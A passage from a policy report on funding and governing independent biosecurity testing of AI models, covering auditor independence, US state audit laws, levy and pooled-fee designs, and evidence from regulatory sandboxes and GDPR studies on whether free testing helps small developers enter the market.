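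The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please clients who might hire them again, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. About three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year under either system, so better incentives for auditors did not solve the problem of companies avoiding audits.

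### Applying the Gujarat rules to biological evaluations

A biosecurity programme could copy most of this. It would approve several testers, exclude any with a conflict of interest, and draw lots to assign one to each model. A developer worried about sharing its weights with an outside tester could reject one name before the draw. With five approved testers, that would leave four, so the developer could avoid a tester it distrusted but could not choose a lenient one.

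Back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where both groups measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, because two biologists may honestly disagree about whether a model's answer would help an attacker. The programme should therefore back-check automated tests first. Repeating four of 20 full evaluations would cost $1 million at the earlier estimate of $250,000 each, but repeating only the automated part would cost about $40,000.

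A 20% rate may also be too low for a tester that runs few evaluations. If a tester distorts *k* evaluations and the programme checks each with a probability of 20%, the chance of checking at least one distorted evaluation is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That is 89% for ten distorted evaluations but only 59% for four. A 50% rate would raise the chance for four to 94%. A check still has to be thorough enough to find the distortion.

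### What the new audit laws require

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. It applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

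Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's law requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law also has detailed rules on screening for conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. On a plain reading, Scale AI could not audit Meta while Meta owned part of it. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the audit.

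These rules on access and ownership are strong, but the developer still hires the auditor, which is the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, including those about its own safety framework, so a company with weak biological tests could pass if it carried them out as promised.

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that assess AI models. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The organisation may charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year it must report any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. The agency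 must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest.

Developers don't have to use these organisations, but some might choose to because a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit isn't conclusive. The ban on paying auditors by results removes the most direct incentive to favour a client, but an auditor can still expect more work from a client it pleases. The law doesn't provide for assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool or rechecking their work.

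SB 813 could also let large companies shape the standards. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may stop one another from writing rules that favor only one of them, but the large ones can all gain from a standard that is expensive to meet. The agency is required to consult startups only "as appropriate". It could correct this by inviting five engineers from small developers and paying each for 100 hours, which would cost about $50,000 in total.

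The other Californian law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version would have let the public report auditor misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the responsible agency's estimate that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISSI's annual appropriation, so even a system that leaves testing to private firms can be expensive for the state.

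The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but only for the six companies that signed it. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

### Comparing ways to pay

| Design | Main advantage | Main danger | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | No tested company can withdraw the money | Politicians can cut the budget or direct the work | None |
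| Donations from AI companies | Quick to arrange | Donors can leave, or give only for work they like | None |
| Compulsory levy by size | Steady income from those best able to pay | Large payers may lobby for influence or a lower rate | None below the threshold |
| Fees paid into a pool | The tester's income doesn't depend on pleasing a client | The pool's manager could favour some testers | A small fee, if larger companies pay more |
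| Licensed auditors that clients hire | More organisations can offer tests | Developers choose lenient auditors | The full price, unless someone subsidises it |

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab receives both public money and donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. The donations allow it to do far more than the public money alone would. But if the donations arrive in yearly instalments, the lab's managers will have a reason to keep the donors happy. The companies could remove most of that pressure by paying everything into a trust at the start and giving up any say in how the trustees spend it.

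A levy on AI companies would fund shared services without depending on the companies' goodwill. Suppose three companies have annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. A levy of 0.01% on revenue above $500 million would raise $9.85 million a year, enough for 39 full evaluations. A developer with $10 million in revenue would pay nothing. If the three companies and 28 small developers split the same bill equally, each would pay about $318,000, which is 3.2% of that developer's revenue.

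The largest company would pay 60% of the levy, but it could not withhold payment over a report it disliked. Other industries already have similar charges. The United States funds the body that inspects company auditors mainly through a charge on listed companies. The charge is based on market value, and the smallest companies are exempt. In 2025 Britain introduced a compulsory levy on gambling companies to fund research and the prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Before that, the companies could largely decide how much to give and who received it.

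A levy needs legislation, and companies would argue about how much of their revenue comes from AI. Until a government passes one, pooled fees are probably the best substitute. Large developers would pay the full price into a fund, small ones would pay a token amount, and a neutral manager would assign the testers. But a voluntary pool depends on large developers choosing to join. A government could encourage them by buying only models tested through the pool, as long as small developers could get a test in time.

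Tax money would still be necessary for testing models whose developers will not cooperate, since nobody pays a fee for those tests.

### A checklist for judging independence

A funder or developer can ask any testing body these questions. The ones about publication and repeat testing are the most important, because those practices make other kinds of influence easier to detect. A new body will have no track record to cite in answer to the last question, so its written rules matter more.

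| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its money? | No tested company, and no single donor within the next two years | One funder supplies most of the income and renews it yearly |
| Who chooses the tester for each model? | A neutral manager, by lot | The developer |
| Does the tester's pay depend on the result or on repeat business? | No, a pool pays a fixed fee | The developer decides whether to hire it again |
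| What access did it get? | Reports list what it requested and what it was refused | Reports say only that it had access |
| Who can delay a report? | Anyone who does must give a reason and meet a deadline | A company or official can delay it indefinitely |
| Who repeats its tests? | Another organisation repeats a random share | Nobody |
| Can staff assess a former employer? | Not for at least two years | It has no rule |
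| Who wrote its standards? | A group that included small developers and independent biologists | Mainly the companies that it tests |
| Who can dismiss the director? | A board, for published reasons | One official, without explanation |
| Has it published a result that a funder disliked? | Yes, and the funder stayed or the body survived the loss | No, despite many reports |

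## Judging whether public provision lowers the barrier to entry

A free testing service can be secure, independent and well run without making the market any easier to enter. It helps newcomers only if all of these things are true:

1. Small developers face a duty to test, whether from a law, a customer, an insurer or a hosting platform.
2. The cost of meeting that duty stops some of them from building or releasing a model.
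3. The free service removes most of the cost.
4. Without the cost, more small developers enter the market or stay in business.

If any of them is false, the service may still reduce the danger of misuse, but it does not answer the moat argument.

### Who has to test

Most small developers have no legal duty to test, partly because lawmakers listened to complaints about cost. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers addressed opposition by raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

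A company with less revenue must still publish basic facts about its model, such as the release date and intended uses, if the model crosses the computing threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Smaller developers seem not to need the risk assessment, because it follows from a framework that only large developers must have. Few small companies will reach the threshold, since 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. A project that spent $5 million, all of it on chips, would reach 2.4% of the threshold.

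The thresholds could change, because a state department must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. Even if they don't change, cheaper chips will let more companies reach them.

Fear of lawsuits may affect more small developers than the statutes do. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) warn that the costly biological tests leading companies report could count as industry best practice, putting small companies that can't afford them at greater legal risk. They give no prices, and running existing benchmarks costs only about $5,000, so their argument applies mainly to tests that use private questions or expert red-teaming.

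Insurers could also demand tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells liability cover. The price and availability of that cover depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025). AIUC's co-founder compares the standard to SOC 2, a security certificate that start-ups use to win the trust of large customers (Fortune, 2025). He told VentureBeat that AIUC's tests had helped the start-up Ada win a contract with a large social media company. Trout, who works for AIUC, says some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies.

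These claims come from people who sell insurance, and they concern AI agents in general. There is little public evidence that insurers ask for biological tests. Insurers may not find such tests very useful. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluations are not fit for underwriting, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

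For most small developers, any pressure to test comes from a customer or a lawyer. A programme can find out how common this is by asking every applicant, "Who wanted this test?"

### A $5 million project and a $500 million project

The itemised bill for a hosted model was between $400,000 and $670,000 in the first year. Suppose a developer's bill is $600,000 and a public service covers $400,000 of it by supplying the private questions and doing the red-teaming and most of the work of building a classifier. The developer still pays the remaining $200,000 for installing and running the classifier, reviewing flagged exchanges, legal advice, the report and the existing benchmarks.

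| Cost | Share of a $5 million project | Share of a $500 million project |
|---|---|---|
| Full bill for a hosted model, $600,000 | 12% | 0.12% |
| The same bill after the service covers $400,000 | 4% | 0.04% |
| Open-weight release, $100,000 to $260,000 | 2% to 5.2% | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| Existing benchmarks and basic fine-tuning test, $15,000 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

Twelve per cent of the budget is a serious burden for the small project. If it spends $3 million on 15 staff and $2 million on computing, $600,000 would pay for three employees or 30% of the computing. The service would save the project the cost of two employees.

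However, the small project also has a hundredth of its rival's total budget. It can buy far less computing power and will struggle to match the salaries large companies pay good engineers. Even a free service that covered its whole biosecurity bill would remove neither disadvantage.

A model of entry in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) helps show how many projects the cost of testing might stop. In the model, a developer builds a product if it expects revenue to exceed the cost. A testing requirement that raises the cost therefore stops only the projects whose expected revenue falls between the old cost and the new one. Suppose 100 teams each consider a $5 million project, and their expected revenues are spread evenly between zero and $20 million. Without the requirement, 75 go ahead. If testing adds $600,000 to the cost, 72 go ahead,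 and if a public service covers $400,000 of that, 74 do.

The loss would be larger if most teams expected to barely break even, or if investors refused to pay for testing on top of the $5 million. It would be zero if developers ignored the duty. The RAND review found low take-up of testing, which suggests many might.

This also limits how much the service can save developers. A developer that would have paid for red-teaming saves up to $170,000 when a public body does it for free, but one that would have skipped it saves nothing and has to spend staff time preparing for the test. Testing makes the second developer's release safer for the public, but it also makes entry slightly harder for that developer.

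### The British sandbox for financial start-ups

Some of the best evidence on whether a regulator's help brings in newcomers comes from finance. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. The sandbox takes firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the trial and guides the firm through the authorisation paperwork.

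*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that entered later. This removes much of the selection problem, because the FCA had judged both groups worth admitting. Over the two years after entry, the firms that had entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Comparing sandbox firms with matched firms that never took part gave similar results.

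Smaller and younger firms gained the most. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice was part of the benefit. The effect was strongest in the first six months, which is consistent with admission itself reassuring investors. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

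Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same scheme. They paired each sandbox firm with a start-up of the same age in the same industry. The sandbox firms raised money more often, but this was already true before they entered the sandbox. They raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the FCA mainly picked better companies. This part of the study included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. They also say that different statistical methods may explain part of the disagreement with the other study.

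Firms outside the sandbox did show signs of benefiting. Two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry, and after a year more of the industry's start-ups raised money. The effect showed up at only some of the time lags tested, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A biosecurity service could copy the sandbox's advice and its reassurance to investors, but not its quicker route to legal permission, because most AI developers don't need permission to release a model. However, the FCA chose firms with promising products, while a testing centre should give its full evaluations to models with worrying scores, so investors might take it as bad news that a start-up had received one. The centre could avoid this by naming a developer only when it publishes the final result, after the developer has had time to fix any problems.

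One reason to publish lessons from each evaluation, with the dangerous details removed, is that they could help companies that don't use the service. If one company learns how to meet a customer's demand for evidence, others can follow the same steps.

### Apps before and after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful contrast because it reached very small developers. Since May 2018 it has applied to firms that process EU residents' personal data, wherever they are based.

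Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much. Developers often can't predict which app will succeed, so a compliance cost that halves the number of attempts also removes many of the successes.

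In a reply to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google removed many of these apps itself. The company was carrying out its first large purge of outdated apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law applied there too.

The Oxford reply casts serious doubt on the claim that the law drove out a third of apps. It is less convincing on the fall in new apps, since a purge of old apps would not explain it. It suggests that stricter reviews and changes to Google's search rankings discouraged new developers, but it doesn't measure either effect.

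In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers about their own decisions, which avoids the problem of Google's purge. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. This is good evidence that compliance costs stop some small projects, though probably not as many as the headline figures imply.

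A fixed testing cost is a smaller share of the total for language models than for apps, because language models cost so much more to build. University biology models are more like apps in this respect, and some cost far less to train than to test. The groups that build them would benefit most from free automated tests if a funder or journal ever required testing.

In the same survey, 85% of the developers named administrative burdens as a challenge of compliance, 48% named additional costs and 36% named a lack of knowledge about the details. A programme that paid for tests but required a long application might therefore not address the most common complaint.

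### How free provision could backfire

Free tests could make it easier for legislators to extend duties to small firms, because they would weaken the usual objection, which is cost. SB 53 already combines duties with public help by setting up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. So far, though, California has raised its revenue threshold, which exempts more companies. Legislators could reduce the risk to small developers by suspending any duty on them whenever the service cannot test their models within a fixed time. Extending duties to small firms may also be the right decision if a small developer's model is dangerous.

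Waiting for a free test can cost more than paying for one. A team of 15 costs about $250,000 a month, so a seven-week wait would use up the $400,000 saving if the team had nothing else to do. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a queue at the government's testing centre would force companies to either launch late or launch untested and accept the legal risk. They want the centre to set standards after public consultation, and NIST to accredit private testers who would certify that companies meet those standards. Private testers would charge, so small developers would need vouchers or some other subsidy.

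Another risk is that large companies' practice becomes the standard, which is one of the routes to capture described earlier. A ten-person company would then get free help with steps it never needed to take. The programme can look for unnecessary steps by recording which ones change decisions about models. If a test costs $20,000 and has not changed any release in two years, small developers should be able to skip it.

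Large companies would save money too, which critics may see as a subsidy for the firms that need it least. If both projects in the table use the service, each saves $400,000, which is 8% of the small project's budget and 0.08% of the large one's, so the small developer's disadvantage still shrinks. But if five large and five small projects used the service, half of the $4 million subsidy would go to companies that could have paid. Charging large companies the full price would avoid this and still keep them as users. Their use matters because cybersecurity services that large organisations relied on found it easier to keep their funding.

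Finally, a developer may stop worrying after a good result. Security writer Zeltser's advice on AIUC-1 certificates shows how this happens. He tells buyers to check which model versions and tools the audit covered, because a vague description probably leaves out what they will use. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some safety requirements. A biological testing service should avoid the word "pass", list what it did not test, and put an expiry date on every result.

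### What the different camps want

Supporters of open weights set out their position in a letter dated 24 July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies backing it that day, and CBS News later reported more than 70. By 3 August, the published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 companies and organisations. They include Nvidia, Amazon and EleutherAI, the nonprofit that worked on data filtering.

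The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that this keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. They accept that nobody can recall a published model, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They also ask governments to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to give start-ups and researchers better access to computing.

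The letter doesn't mention biology, but a free biological test would fit its request for shared evaluation frameworks. A rule requiring developers to take the test before release might not fit, because it would apply before anyone had demonstrated harm. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights. Many signatories would also profit from wider use of open models, since chip makers and cloud companies sell the computing that runs them.

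Biosecurity groups put more weight on acting before an attack. Hopkins and colleagues of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argue that voluntary standards penalise companies that invest in safety while others avoid the expense. They want certification to protect careful companies in court. They object to letting developers choose among certifiers with different standards, because developers would look for the least demanding one. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes licensed private auditors who would enforce safety outcomes defined by the government. It also warns that excessive regulation could slow American medical research.

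Critics who worry about regulatory capture distrust rules that large companies request. They could point to June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly asked Congress for more safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the July letter, which is compatible with that request because a company can support biological safeguards and oppose a ban on open weights.

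Some critics also distrust the remedy. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox*, special schemes for selected financial firms can lead to favouritism and leave customers unsure which products are reliable. The paper recommends open entry rules that admit as many qualified firms as possible, and letting industry groups manage entry for their members. Open entry would suit automated biological tests but not red-teaming, because testers' time is scarce.

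*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting developers publish more capable models openly when credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable, and restricting access when it does not. The paper finds no common standard for this decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Public tests could supply some of the evidence for these decisions.

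All of these groups could support free, voluntary tests. They mainly disagree about whether developers should have to take one before publishing weights, and a programme's results would help settle this. The case for exempting small developers would be strong if two years of screening never found one of their models to be more dangerous than older open-weight models, but an exemption based on company size would be hard to defend if screening found several such models a year.

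### What to measure from the first day

| Measure | What it helps to establish | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked the developer to test | Whether small developers face a duty | Most applicants say that nobody asked |
| Money and staff hours the developer spent on testing | Whether the service removes the cost | Users spend as much as similar non-users |
| Days from application to result, and days of delay to the release | Whether waiting cancels the saving | Small developers wait longer than large ones |
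| Applications, refusals and withdrawals, by size of developer | Whether the service reaches newcomers | Small developers often give up halfway |
| Developers releasing their first model, each quarter | Whether entry rises | No change compared with similar fields |
| Developers still active after one and two years | Whether more of them survive | Users close as often as non-users |
| Worrying results, and how many developers fixed the problem | Whether models become safer | Developers release the model unchanged |

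The programme should start counting first-time developers at least a year before it opens, because developers may change their plans as soon as they hear about a new duty or service, as Janßen and colleagues point out about the GDPR. The programme should also record changes at the sites where developers publish models. If Hugging Face deleted thousands of abandoned models in the month the service opened, an analyst unaware of the deletions could make the same mistake that the Oxford researchers found in the app study.

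Applicants can't explain why other developers stayed away. Each year, the programme could phone 50 eligible developers that did not apply and ask whether they had heard of the service, needed it or distrusted it. At an hour per call, the calls would take one person a little over a week.

### A comparison group that could show an effect

The fairest comparison would come from using a lottery to allocate extra help, such as a biologist's time, a classifier and advice on the report. Every applicant should still get the automated screening, and any model with a worrying score should get a full evaluation immediately, because withholding one for an experiment would be dangerous.

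Suppose 60 small developers want help with biosecurity testing and safeguards, and the programme has room for 30. It draws lots, helps the winners now and helps the other 30 a year later. Both groups wanted the service and the draw decided who got it first, so any difference between them during that year can't be due to the programme picking better companies.

Sixty developers are too few to show a moderate effect on releases. If about 60% of each group would normally release a model within the year, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. The programme would need about 150 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%. Developers publish only about 28 new families of open-weight models a year, so recruiting 300 developers would take more than ten years even if every family came from a different developer and all of them took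 part.

Time savings are much easier to detect. If developers' staff time on testing typically varies by about six weeks around the average, a comparison of two groups of 30 developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over four weeks. That would show whether the service saves staff time, but not whether more developers enter.

Entry is easier to study among university groups, because they produce so many biology models. The programme could invite 40 universities, open the service at 20 of them chosen at random, and add the others after a year. It would count how many groups at each university released their first model, including groups that never applied for the service. Published guidance would reach all 40 universities, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the tests and personal help.

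Before drawing lots, the programme should publish which results it will count as failure and arrange for an outside researcher to analyse the data. For example, it might commit to redesigning the service if developers save less than half of the expected $400,000, or if the median small developer waits more than seven weeks.
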